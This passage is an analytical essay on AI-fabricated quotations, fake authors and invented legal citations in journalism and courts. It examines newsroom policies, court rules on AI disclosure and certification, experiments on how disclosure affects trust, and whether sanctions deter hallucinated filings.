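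Edwards took full responsibility and said that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had played no part in the error. He had lost his job by the end of February, as Dupré first reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Techdirt accepts that he should have checked but argues that media owners share the blame, because they push for constant output while cutting the editors who might catch mistakes. That seems fair up to a point. The site had at least two reasons to have someone else check the blog, since the article had two authors and Edwards had a fever.

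### Mediahuis

A month later Peter Vandermeersch, a much more senior journalist, made a similar admission. He had edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and run the Irish arm of its owner, Mediahuis, before becoming the group's "Journalism and Society" fellow. He wrote a newsletter about preserving journalistic standards in the age of AI, and Mediahuis newspapers also ran some of the pieces.

Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, could not find the source of quotations from eight people in Vandermeersch's piece on a special issue of CJR. The words were not in the issue or anywhere else he looked. One of the eight was Emily Bell of Columbia University, who tells the story in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Van den Bos later found false quotations in 15 of 53 posts. *NRC* published the findings on 19 March, although they concerned its former editor. According to Euronews (2026), *NRC* reported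 that some quotations did not appear in the articles and studies Vandermeersch had cited, and seven of the people he quoted confirmed they had not said the words.

Vandermeersch said that he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and "wrongly put words into people's mouths" where he should have paraphrased. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) points out that this leaves two possibilities. The software may have produced whole quotations that he failed to verify, or it may have produced summaries that he turned into direct speech. The second would be a worse breach, because every reporter knows what quotation marks mean.

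Bell objects that the words attributed to her could not have been a paraphrase, because she had said nothing they could be based on. None of the eight experts appeared in the issue. Bell co-hosts a podcast connected with it, but she had not made the remark there or, as far as she could tell, anywhere else. Her objection is convincing for those eight quotations, but Vandermeersch's explanation may still be accurate for some of the others.

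Bell spent some time searching for the remark attributed to her, that the next frontier of journalism was "immersive understanding", and Google's AI summary sent her to somebody else's speech. The writer should do the checking, because a writer can prove a quotation is genuine with one page or one minute of a recording, while the person misquoted has to search everything they have ever said in public and can never quite finish.

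Vandermeersch also admitted he had known for months about problems with some of the quotations and had corrected nothing. The Irish Times argues that he should at least have told the editors of the Irish papers that ran the pieces, who had reported to him until recently. Mediahuis suspended him temporarily. Its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, said the group already had strict rules requiring diligence and human oversight, according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*.

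### Why a summary can pass for a quotation

On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority after opposition members joined his party. The article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as telling the "turncoats" in a March speech to "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". The next day a reader named Iris told the reporter, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, on Bluesky that she had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and could not find the remark.

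The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, explaining that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's political views and presented the summary as his own words. It added that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) reports the newspaper's fuller explanation that Stevis-Gridneff had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks, and it gave her links to a video of a speech and what looked like quotations transcribed from it. A spokesperson blamed the delay on her not using Bluesky regularly. The false version had also run in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

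An invented quotation like this is hard to notice because it fits what people already know. Poilievre did object to the defections, so the remark would have sounded like him to an editor and matched the position a fact-checker would have found. To learn what he had actually said and proposed, they would have had to check the speech itself.

The link also made the text look more reliable. A quotation beside a video of the speech appears to be supported by it, but the reader has to play the video to check. Playing a half-hour speech takes much longer than copying two lines, so a reporter on a deadline has a strong reason to assume that the quotation matches the video.

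Style is a weak clue to whether AI wrote a quotation. The Irish Times thought the one attributed to Bell was obviously AI writing, superficially plausible but empty, then conceded that media executives talked that way long before chatbots. A reporter who pastes a summary into research notes may also be unable to tell a week later which lines were verbatim. Writers have long blamed muddled notes for accidental plagiarism, and the old remedy still works, which is to mark exact words when copying them and write down where they came from.

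Readers ordinarily take quotation marks to mean that the speaker used those words, as the US Supreme Court recognised in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). But the court also held that a writer's deliberate change to a public figure's words counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes their meaning, which gives some leeway to an accurate summary presented as a quotation. The Poilievre quotation got the substance wrong as well as the wording. In the genuine remark that replaced it, from a speech in April, he said that "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". He was proposing a change to the rules, whereas the false quotation had him demanding that particular people resign that night.

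### Writers and experts who do not exist

Even an accurate article can come from an author who does not exist, and an editor who checks only the text will miss this. In 2025 Jacob Furedi, who had recently launched the newsletter *Dispatch*, received a pitch from a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado used as a secretive training ground for death investigators. The Mill reports that he could find nothing about Gravemont online and realised the town did not exist. He took his doubts to the trade publication Press Gazette.

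Blanchard had already written for *Wired* and Business Insider, which both removed her work. *Wired* had become suspicious over her invoice, according to Tobitt. The magazine later admitted that it had not put her article through its normal fact-checking. Furedi caught the deception before publication by looking up a place, which is part of checking any story and did not require him to suspect the author first.

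On 7 April 2026, the *Mississippi Free Press* published a column about the gig economy that had seemed unremarkable to the editor who accepted it, Kevin Edwards. Then the writer sent an invoice in a different name. Edwards wrote in the paper that the social media links in the writer's email signature were dead or nonexistent. He searched for the name together with a company on the writer's résumé and found another editor who had detected the same person's deception before publishing anything. The headshot was also AI-generated, and many other columns in Edwards's inbox came from fake authors, according to Plagiarism Today's *Mississippi Publication Accidentally Publishes AI Article* (2026).

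"Daniel Robson" failed a different check when he refused a video call with an editor at *Türkiye Today*. The editor then asked Les Perreaux, who runs the Canadian magazine *Policy Options* and had dealt with Robson, to vouch for him. Perreaux realised that he couldn't, and he raised the alarm on 24 September 2026. Canadian outlets withdrew Robson's work, according to a Canadian Press report carried by Global News. *Türkiye Today* concluded that the persona seemed intended to attack Moroccan dissidents. Perreaux regards AI as the smaller part of the story, an "accelerant" for a deception with a person behind it.

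Fake authors can build a reputation because each publication treats their earlier articles as a reference. Blanchard's *Wired* byline would have reassured most editors, though *Wired* had never established who she was. A list of past articles shows only that other editors accepted them. Asking one of those editors whether they have met or spoken to the writer is a much better check, and it exposed Robson.

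Comparing the name on an invoice with the byline is a good check, but it usually comes too late because newsrooms tend to pay after they publish. An editor could instead ask new contributors for their payment details when commissioning the work. A video call also helps, although software can now fake a face. A refusal to join one proves little by itself, since some writers have good reasons to hide their faces. If a writer needs a pseudonym, one senior editor can confirm the real identity and keep it private.

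The same problem affects the people articles quote. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026) describes a psychology expert who was "in residence" at an art materials website and widely quoted in the press. A reporter could copy such an expert's emailed comments word for word, and a text search would confirm every quotation. To confirm that the person exists, the reporter would also need to check a source the person does not control, such as a professional register or a university's staff list.

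### Content bought from outside

In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a supplement with a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 titles did not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had produced the list with AI for King Features, a Hearst subsidiary that sells ready-made material to newspapers. None of the organisations that handled the list looked up the books. The *Sun-Times* said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement, and King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia.

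Newspapers buy such material to avoid producing it themselves, and rechecking all of it would remove much of the saving. But readers saw the *Sun-Times*' name on the supplement and had no way of knowing that the newspaper's journalists had not read it. A list of 15 books is quick to check. For longer material, a newspaper could require the supplier to send a source for every factual claim and check a random sample. As with legal citations, a sample can easily miss a single error, though it would almost certainly have exposed a list in which two thirds of the books were invented.

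### What AI does well in newsrooms

AI is most useful to journalists for work that nobody would otherwise have time to do. For an investigation published in October 2024, reporters at the *New York Times* obtained more than 400 hours of recordings of meetings held by a group of election activists. One person would have needed about ten working weeks to listen to all of it. The reporters used software to transcribe the recordings and language models to search the transcripts, then checked the passages they used against the original audio. The software could still have missed something important, but the reporters did not have to rely on it for the accuracy of what they published.

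Cyca, who opposes generative AI in journalism, accepts transcription software. She uses speech recognition to find the right part of an interview and then transcribes the words by hand. She thinks this differs in kind from asking a chatbot for quotations, because speech recognition converts sound into text while a chatbot composes new text. The distinction is less clear than she suggests. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's transcription model inserted invented phrases or sentences into about 1% of the recordings they tested. Newer models may do better, but returning to the recording protects her from such errors whichever model she uses.

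AI translation lets reporters read documents and follow news in languages they don't know. They can't check the translation alone, but they usually need only a few sentences of it for the article, and a fluent speaker can compare those with the original in a few minutes. Vandermeersch says he still uses AI for translation, for analysing documents and as a sounding board for ideas. All three uses are reasonable if he stops treating the output as a source.

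Some critics think that talk of responsible use hides a plan to cut jobs. The Irish writer Fintan O'Toole, whom Bell quotes, suspects that Vandermeersch's interest in AI came from his years as an executive concerned with costs. The suspicion may well be right about some owners. It is a reason to ask what a newsroom does with the hours it saves, since some of them must be spent on checking, but it doesn't count against the reporter who uses AI to search 400 hours of audio.

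### Fifty stories a day

Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one writer, Cris Tolomia, produced at least 52 articles for the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026, probably about 20,000 words in all. That pace might leave little time to check facts and quotations. The articles ranged from dog breeds to cybersecurity and were mostly rewrites of material published elsewhere. Waugh supports the claim of heavy AI use partly with a result from Made by Humans, a detector that his own publication, Press Gazette, helped to develop, but the output is more persuasive evidence.

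A person who handles 52 articles in an eight-hour day has about nine minutes for each. At 250 words a minute, reading a 385-word article and its 750-word original takes four and a half minutes, so one person could compare every rewrite with its source in about four hours, though the work would be tiring. This would catch anything the software had added, but it would not show whether the original was right. If each article contained six claims that needed tracing to a company filing, a study or a speech, at two minutes per claim, tracing them all would take more than ten hours, not counting writing and editing.

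These figures do not show that Quartz's articles are inaccurate, and high volume can be safe if the software has little freedom. In 2014 the Associated Press (AP) began automating its reports on company earnings and went from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000. The programs put figures from a financial database into sentences that people had designed in advance. They still failed sometimes. In 2015 a program that had not allowed for a share split produced a report that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71% that year. But AP could trace the fault and fix it for every later story, which is much harder with a language model.

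Readers learn little from a promise of human review unless they know what the reviewers do. Times Intelligence Media Group, which runs 15 British local news sites, says in its terms that professional editors or journalists approve all material before publication. Press Gazette's *Robot local news reporter confuses Enfield, Connecticut, with North London* found six stories on the group's sites that wrongly presented places or companies elsewhere as British. One reported a permit for a Utah mill owned by Anfield Energy as Liverpool news. Several linked to their source articles, so anyone who had clicked would have seen the mistake.

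### What the rules ask a person to check

AP gave its reporters the clearest instruction in its August 2023 standards, which require them to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as "unvetted source material". The same sourcing rules apply as for any other tip, so reporters must confirm the material elsewhere before using it. Under that rule, a reporter who read the text beside the video of Poilievre's speech would have had reason to watch the speech.

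The BBC's guidance requires people to oversee and approve AI use in its output. In a trial announced in June 2025, AI rewrote stories from local reporters in the BBC's house style, and a senior journalist had to review each one before publication. This makes a named person responsible, which AP's instruction alone does not. But the journalist can catch errors only by comparing the rewritten version with the reporter's original, and one who reads only the new version is doing what Rosenbaum's editors did.

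IPSO, the British press regulator, requires newsrooms to take care over accuracy but does not tell them how to check. Its Editors' Code also requires them to correct significant errors promptly and with due prominence, however the errors arose. The Code makes editors responsible for outside contributors, so a British paper that had run the reading list could not have defended itself by blaming the supplier. Any reader can complain to IPSO about a significant inaccuracy, not just the person misquoted. This helps when a reader like Iris notices an error first, but the complaints process works only after publication.

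The three approaches fit together fairly well, since one directs the reporter, one the editor and one the publisher. AP's seems the most valuable, because the reporter usually knows which words came from software and may be the only person who does. Mediahuis had an even more specific rule, that direct quotations must represent the words spoken, but Vandermeersch broke it. An editor could not have detected the breach by reading his copy.

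The *New York Times* has instead tried restricting the tools, at least for freelancers. Its staff policy says that any use of generative AI "must begin with factual information vetted by our journalists", which is hard to reconcile with asking a tool to find a politician's remarks. After the Poilievre correction, it reminded freelancers of a much stricter rule. According to the memo reproduced in Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, they may not submit anything that AI has generated, modified or enhanced, or put any material for their *Times* work into generative tools. Read literally, that could stop a freelancer from using a generative tool to search their own interview transcripts, even if they checked every line against the recording.

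A duty to verify is easier to check than a ban, because an editor can see whether each quotation has a link, a page number or a time in a recording beside it, and can open a few of them before the story runs. An editor can't tell from a finished article whether its writer obeyed a ban. A ban is simpler to state and may suit freelancers whom editors hardly know, but the Poilievre error came from a staff bureau chief.

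## Telling people that AI was used

Readers of the *New York Times* learned that an AI tool had supplied Pierre Poilievre's supposed words only because one of them looked for the speech. Disclosure means telling a court, a student or a reader at the start that one used AI, and for what. People often confuse it with certification, in which the signer vouches that the citations are right or that someone has checked them. Some courts add to the confusion by asking for both in the same sentence of an order.

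### One brief under two rules

Suppose a lawyer has ChatGPT draft a brief that cites ten cases, one of which does not exist. She files it unread and states in a footnote that ChatGPT wrote it. She has disclosed her use of AI, but she could not truthfully certify the citations. Now suppose she looks up all ten cases, replaces the fake one and signs a statement that she has checked every citation, but does not mention ChatGPT. The brief is sound and her certification is true, but she has broken any rule that requires her to disclose AI use.

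In an Illinois courtroom in November 2026, Tom Applewhite, who represented a man suing United States Steel, kept typing on his phone and reading his answers to the judge from the screen. He admitted that he was using AI. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel saw no sign that he stopped to consider whether the answers were accurate, according to The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*. She found no invented citations in his written filings and did not sanction him, as IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* reports, but she banned AI from oral argument in her court.

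### What courts require

Florida changed from one kind of rule to the other in 2026. Several local courts had ordered filers to disclose AI use. In May, courts in Miami-Dade and Broward counties required filers to state that they had used generative AI and had verified every citation, according to EIN Presswire's *Miami-Dade, Broward courts issue unified AI disclosure rules*. But the courts exempted anyone who used AI only for routine research, finding authorities or checking citations. These uses are the most likely to put a fake case into a brief. The lawyer in *Mercante*, who used an AI tool to find cases, apparently would not have had to make this statement.

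Days later, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced these orders with a single rule. *In re Amendments* (2026), No. SC2026-0673, requires everyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June. In a separate order, the court called the local requirements reasonable but a "patchwork", and barred Florida's courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification rules.

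In Florida, the signer certifies that the citations are accurate, not that they checked them, so a lawyer who never opened a case can sign truthfully if the citations happen to be right. It is also unclear whether a real case cited for something it did not decide counts as "accurately cited". The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, Oklahoma and four other states, will close both gaps on 1 January 2027. A signature there will then certify that a human has independently verified that the authorities exist, the quotations are accurate and each authority supports the point it is cited for, according to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026).

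The Tenth Circuit's September draft rule covered only documents prepared with generative AI. The final rule applies whether or not the filer used AI, although *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) still describes it as limited to AI-prepared documents. The broader rule is easier to enforce because a judge who finds a false citation does not have to work out where it came from. A federal judge in Oklahoma, for example, could not tell whether some citations came from AI or from "exceptionally sloppy work", according to Ropes & Gray. The lawyer had failed to verify the citations either way, but had AI use to disclose only if AI had produced them.

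In a 2026 Ontario case, a lawyer's written argument contained seven fake quotations attributed to real cases. The lawyer denied using AI, but the court did not accept the denial. Mondaq's *Ontario's New AI Rules* explains that since 1 September, Ontario lawyers have had to sign a statement that every authority they cite is genuine and supports the point they cite it for. A court can apply that rule without deciding whether the lawyer used AI.

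Oklahoma County and Canadian County, both in the state of Oklahoma, require filers to verify the accuracy of any document they produced with AI, according to Focal News' *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification Rules* (2026), a November report from a small local site. The counties' wording matches a rule that the state's highest criminal court adopted in February. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026) covers any part of a document that AI "produced or modified", so it applies to invented testimony as well as invented cases. It does not require the filer to mention AI. The presiding judge, Gary Lumpkin, added that a lawyer's signature already certified that the citations and quotations were correct.

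A lawyer in Oklahoma City may therefore face a different rule in each courthouse. The state Supreme Court decided in March 2026 that disclosure of AI assistance "shall not be required", as Ray reports in *State Supreme Court advises caution in use of AI*. But in the same city, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Oklahoma requires filers who draft with generative AI to name the program and identify the passages it was used for (*In re*, 2023). They must also certify that they checked the document against print reports, legal databases or other reliable sources.

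Judges in Cherokee County, near Atlanta, began requiring AI disclaimers in October 2026 after lawyers used AI to draft motions in a murder case, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026). New York's state court rules, by contrast, have expressly allowed AI in filings since June without requiring disclosure, as McKinstry, Howington and Strickland (2026) explain in *4 Tips For Using AI To Max Fee Awards*.

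The Fifth Circuit proposed a certification about AI use in 2023 and dropped it in June 2024. Many lawyers had commented that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). They were right, and the court later fined Heather Hersh for her invented quotations without a new rule, although the existing duty had not stopped her from filing them.

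### Whether judges should disclose

None of these filing rules applies to judges. Florida's order lets its courts set their own rules for employees' use of AI, and the US interim guidance only suggests that judges consider whether to disclose their own use of AI. English judges do not have to disclose it either, although one, Christopher McNall, has done so.

Judges have decent reasons not to disclose that they used AI. They do not tell the parties which clerk wrote the first draft, and a losing party could turn any mention of AI into a ground of appeal. Disclosure can also draw criticism. After Judge Xavier Rodriguez talked openly to a newspaper about using AI, an appeal judge criticised him in a published opinion.

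Still, judges should tell the parties when they rely on an AI summary instead of reading the evidence, or on a chatbot for a fact or the meaning of a word. They don't need to disclose using AI to correct grammar. Judges could also certify their own citations. In Mississippi, certifying that someone in chambers had opened every cited case would have helped the parties more than disclosing the use of Perplexity, because nobody could honestly have signed that certification while the ruling cited *Cousins*.

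### What publishers in the EU must tell readers

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires organisations and professionals who use AI to generate or alter text, and publish it to inform the public "on matters of public interest", to disclose that the text is artificially generated or manipulated. The same paragraph covers deepfakes, with different exceptions. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date.

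Publishers do not have to label a text if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions must be met. A website that automatically posts AI-written election news without human review has to label it, even if the site's owner accepts full responsibility for the site.

Most established newspapers can therefore use AI without telling their readers. If a Paris newspaper had published the article with the false Poilievre quotation, the article would probably have needed no label, because editors would have reviewed it and the paper would have taken responsibility for it. The Act does not specify how thorough the review must be, so an editor with nine minutes for each article might claim the exception as easily as one who checks every quotation against a recording. In a draft code of practice from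 December 2025, the European Commission's experts proposed that publishers relying on the exception keep a record of the review and of who was responsible. The record would help regulators, but readers would not see it.

The exception gives publishers a reason to have a person read text before they publish it, which probably protects readers better than a label would. But it also means readers can't assume that unlabelled text was produced without AI.

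### What students are told

Students often discover by accident that their teachers used AI. Kashmir Hill's *The Professors Are Using ChatGPT, and Some Students Aren’t Happy About It* (2025) describes a student at Southern New Hampshire University who opened the comments on an essay and found her professor's exchange with ChatGPT, including the marking criteria and a request for "really nice feedback". The professor said that she had read the essay and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university allowed. A student who sees only the finished feedback would not know to ask how AI was used.

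Few rules require universities to tell students that a marker used AI. In Britain and the EU, data protection law requires universities to say what kinds of organisation receive students' personal data, which normally includes an outside AI company that processes their essays. A line in a privacy notice can satisfy this without mentioning marking. The rules on decisions made by software alone usually don't apply if a lecturer looks at the AI mark before deciding the grade. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require more notice, but they do not apply yet.

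Northeastern University in Boston has a broader policy. According to Hill, it requires people there to attribute material to AI when they use it and to review the output for accuracy.

Oklahoma has passed a law on AI in schools, but not in universities. Districts must tell families which student-facing AI tools they use and let parents opt out, according to KGOU's *Building the airplane while it's flying* (2026). AI also cannot be the primary basis for grading. But districts do not seem to have to tell families when a teacher grades with a chatbot, because the Oklahoma Legislature's *S. B. No. 1734* (2026) defines a student-facing tool as one designed for students to use.

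A useful notice would tell students whether the software proposed the mark or only tidied the feedback, whether the marker had decided on a mark before seeing the software's, and how to ask for a person to review the mark. A notice such as "We may use AI to support assessment" gives them almost no information.

### What disclosure does to trust

In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less for admitting to AI use. The experiments varied the job and what participants learned about how it was done. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in people who did not. Students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the loss of trust, and whether disclosure was voluntary or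 compulsory made little difference. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

The experiments measured reactions to short descriptions, mostly of strangers. A student who has had good feedback from a lecturer for two years may react less strongly, and the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. The result is still hard to dismiss because it appeared 13 times.

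Studies of news have found smaller and less consistent effects. In *“Or They Could Just Not Use It?”* (2024), Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed 1,483 Americans AI-generated articles, either labelled as AI-generated or unlabelled. Participants trusted the labelled articles less, by about half a point on an 11-point scale, but did not rate them as less accurate or fair. Listing the article's sources largely removed this loss of trust.

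In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how 4,976 people in the US and Britain responded to headlines with that label. The label lowered people's belief in a headline whether it was true or false, and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. Belief fell mainly because people assumed that AI had done all the writing without supervision, so a vague label can mislead readers about carefully edited work.

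Labels may not make readers more careful, either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and others nothing about the author. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the argument was.

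### Why people keep quiet

Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust when somebody else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. That sounds like a reason to be open, but it depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosing costs an amount of trust $d$, exposure costs $e$, and the chance of exposure is $q$, then keeping quiet is cheaper on average whenever

$$qe<d.$$

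If being exposed harms someone twice as much as disclosing, they do better on average by concealing their AI use as long as the chance of being caught is below one half. Careful people are the least likely to be caught, because AI use is usually discovered through errors. The lawyer who opened all ten cases risks very little by staying silent and would lose trust by disclosing. A purely self-interested lawyer who files unchecked work has more reason to disclose AI use in a footnote.

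In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI at work and presented its output as their own. The survey covers all kinds of jobs, so the figure may differ for lawyers or lecturers.

Disclosure rules can raise $e$ by punishing concealment, but they do little about $q$. A judge cannot tell from an accurate brief whether AI helped to write it, and detectors are too unreliable to establish this. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) similarly notes that court records show only the people who were caught.

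### When disclosure is worth requiring

The best argument for disclosure is that people can contest only what they know about. A student who learns that software proposed their mark can ask whether the lecturer formed a view first. In court, the same issue arises with evidence. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that Ontario's rules committee has proposed requiring parties who offer AI-generated evidence to disclose the system, how it was trained and the prompts, and giving the other side a process to challenge the evidence. The Toronto Lawyers' Association replied that existing law could already deal with such evidence. But an opponent who doesn't know that AI produced an exhibit is unlikely to raise the right objection.

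Specific disclosure also helps checkers know where to look. Westlaw and Lexis now put warnings on court decisions that discuss suspected fake citations. According to the UNC Law Library, Lexis plans to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see whether the case, the quotation or the holding is false. Readers can act on these details far more easily than on a general statement that a document involved AI.

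However, the experiments suggest that disclosure stigmatizes careful use. Disclosure also tends to become boilerplate. Since most law-firm attorneys already use AI every week, a rule requiring disclosure of every use would put the same footnote on most briefs, and judges would stop reading it. The most serious objection is that disclosure can shift the checking to the recipient. A lawyer who warns that a brief "may contain AI-generated errors" leaves the opponent and the judge to find them, though the lawyer is paid to get the citations right.

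These objections seem decisive for citations. Anyone can compare a citation with the case, so a court gains more from certification than from knowing which program the lawyer used. The argument for disclosure is much stronger for marks, machine-generated evidence and facts that a judge got from a chatbot, because the person affected may have no other way to learn that there is something to challenge.

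Checkers can get much of the benefit of disclosure without a public label. If Benj Edwards had told his co-author or an editor at Ars Technica that the quotations had passed through ChatGPT, either could have searched Scott Shambaugh's blog for them before publication. Newsrooms and law firms can require such internal disclosure without losing readers' or clients' trust, provided that colleagues treat it as a request to check the work rather than an admission of wrongdoing.

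## Penalties, written policies and checks built into the work

Asking colleagues to mark passages that came from software helps only if somebody then checks them. Courts have mostly tried to make lawyers check by punishing those who don't. The best record of the results is AI Hallucination Cases, a public database that the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin started in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on the problem.

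Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases listed 149 decisions in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at 712 later that month. It had passed 1,600 by June 2026. Charlotin gave the latest figure, 2,334, in Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (23 November 2026).

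### What the database counts

Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody relied on content AI had made up, and if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing. Many entries record only a warning, and most are not about lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, when the whole database held 2,184. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587.

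Some entries depend on Charlotin's own judgement. In December 2025 an employment tribunal in Scotland published a ruling with false quotations from earlier cases, then corrected it and said the quotations came from the judge's correspondence with a colleague, not from AI. Charlotin still lists the ruling but marks the AI use as alleged. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) warns that he has not fully documented how he collects cases.

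He has built an automated citation checker from the database and offers demonstrations of it, so he has some interest in the problem looking large. But he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

### Why the count can't show whether penalties work

The number of decisions in the database depends on four things. If lawyers and litigants make $N$ filings with AI, a share $e$ contain a serious error, someone catches a share $c$ of those, and courts write about a share $w$ of what gets caught, then the number of decisions is

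$$D = N \times e \times c \times w.$$

Penalties are supposed to lower the error rate, $e$. If they halved it while the number of AI-assisted filings, $N$, tripled, the number of detected errors, $D$, would still rise by half, assuming the share of errors caught, $c$, stayed the same. Nobody knows $N$. Nobody knows $c$ either, because an error that everyone missed leaves no record.

eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the rise in 2025, because in that case people should also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That is a good argument against the idea that Charlotin had simply got better at finding old decisions. It doesn't rule out that judges had started checking more citations, since hardly anyone goes back to check the citations in a brief from 2023.

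*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares the documented US cases of AI hallucination with the roughly 40 million cases filed in the country since January 2023. The rate is about one in 41,000. But most of those filings probably involved no AI, and many would have cited no law, so the rate is a poor measure of the risk in an AI-assisted brief.

The count has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. It would be just as hasty to credit penalties for the fall, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis that supports his explanation for academic references, though it has not been peer-reviewed. But in tests by Liu and colleagues,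 GPT-5.1 produced more false legal citations than an earlier model.

Part of the fall may also disappear, because Charlotin will probably add more decisions from the recent quarters. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 944 decisions from before 2026. The database held only about 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then.

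Errors may also be shifting to kinds that readers catch less often. The company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. In February, the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If that continues, $c$ will fall, and the database could shrink while just as many bad filings reach judges.

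### The range of penalties

Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, and the amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's fees. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers had deleted the fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law that the cases supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up and also dismissed the claims. Reported US penalties for the first quarter of 2026 came to more than $145,000, but a single award as large as the one in *Couvrette* could account for most of that total.

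People without lawyers usually get a warning, but some have to pay large sums. In December 2025 a California appeal court ordered one to pay $64,235 in a fine and costs. According to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), a Canadian lawyer who had used fabricated citations had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

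Losing the right to appear in court can harm a lawyer more than a fine. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing people before it for two years. According to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026), she had cited invented cases and made-up paragraphs attributed to real judgments, many of which a "cursory" search of the court's own database would have exposed. The court said it had spent considerable time checking her work.

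### Whether penalties deter

Alexander (2026) points out that Rule 11 sanctions are meant to deter "others similarly situated", so a judge may also consider a sanction's effect on lawyers who have not yet done anything wrong. Rodriguez (2026) reviews the Rule 11 decisions on AI and concludes that judges have been inconsistent and that the sanctions have failed to deter.

The inconsistency is easy to see in sanctions decisions, but the failure to deter is much harder to establish from them, because they cover only lawyers whom the threat of a penalty did not stop. They leave out lawyers who read about *Mata* and began looking up every case they cited. A better study, which nobody seems to have done, would check the citations in random samples of briefs from before and after a court's first well-publicised sanction, and compare them with briefs from a similar court that had not imposed one.

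Penalties sometimes fail to stop people from offending again. In the New York case where a filing still contained a chatbot's introduction, the court barred further motions in September 2025. The plaintiff filed a flurry of them anyway, and nearly all showed signs of AI fabrication, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In Nevada, a man representing himself received a warning about false citations in December 2025 and another five weeks later, though he may have written the document that led to the second warning before he received the first. Charlotin's entries do not show how many people never offended again after one penalty.

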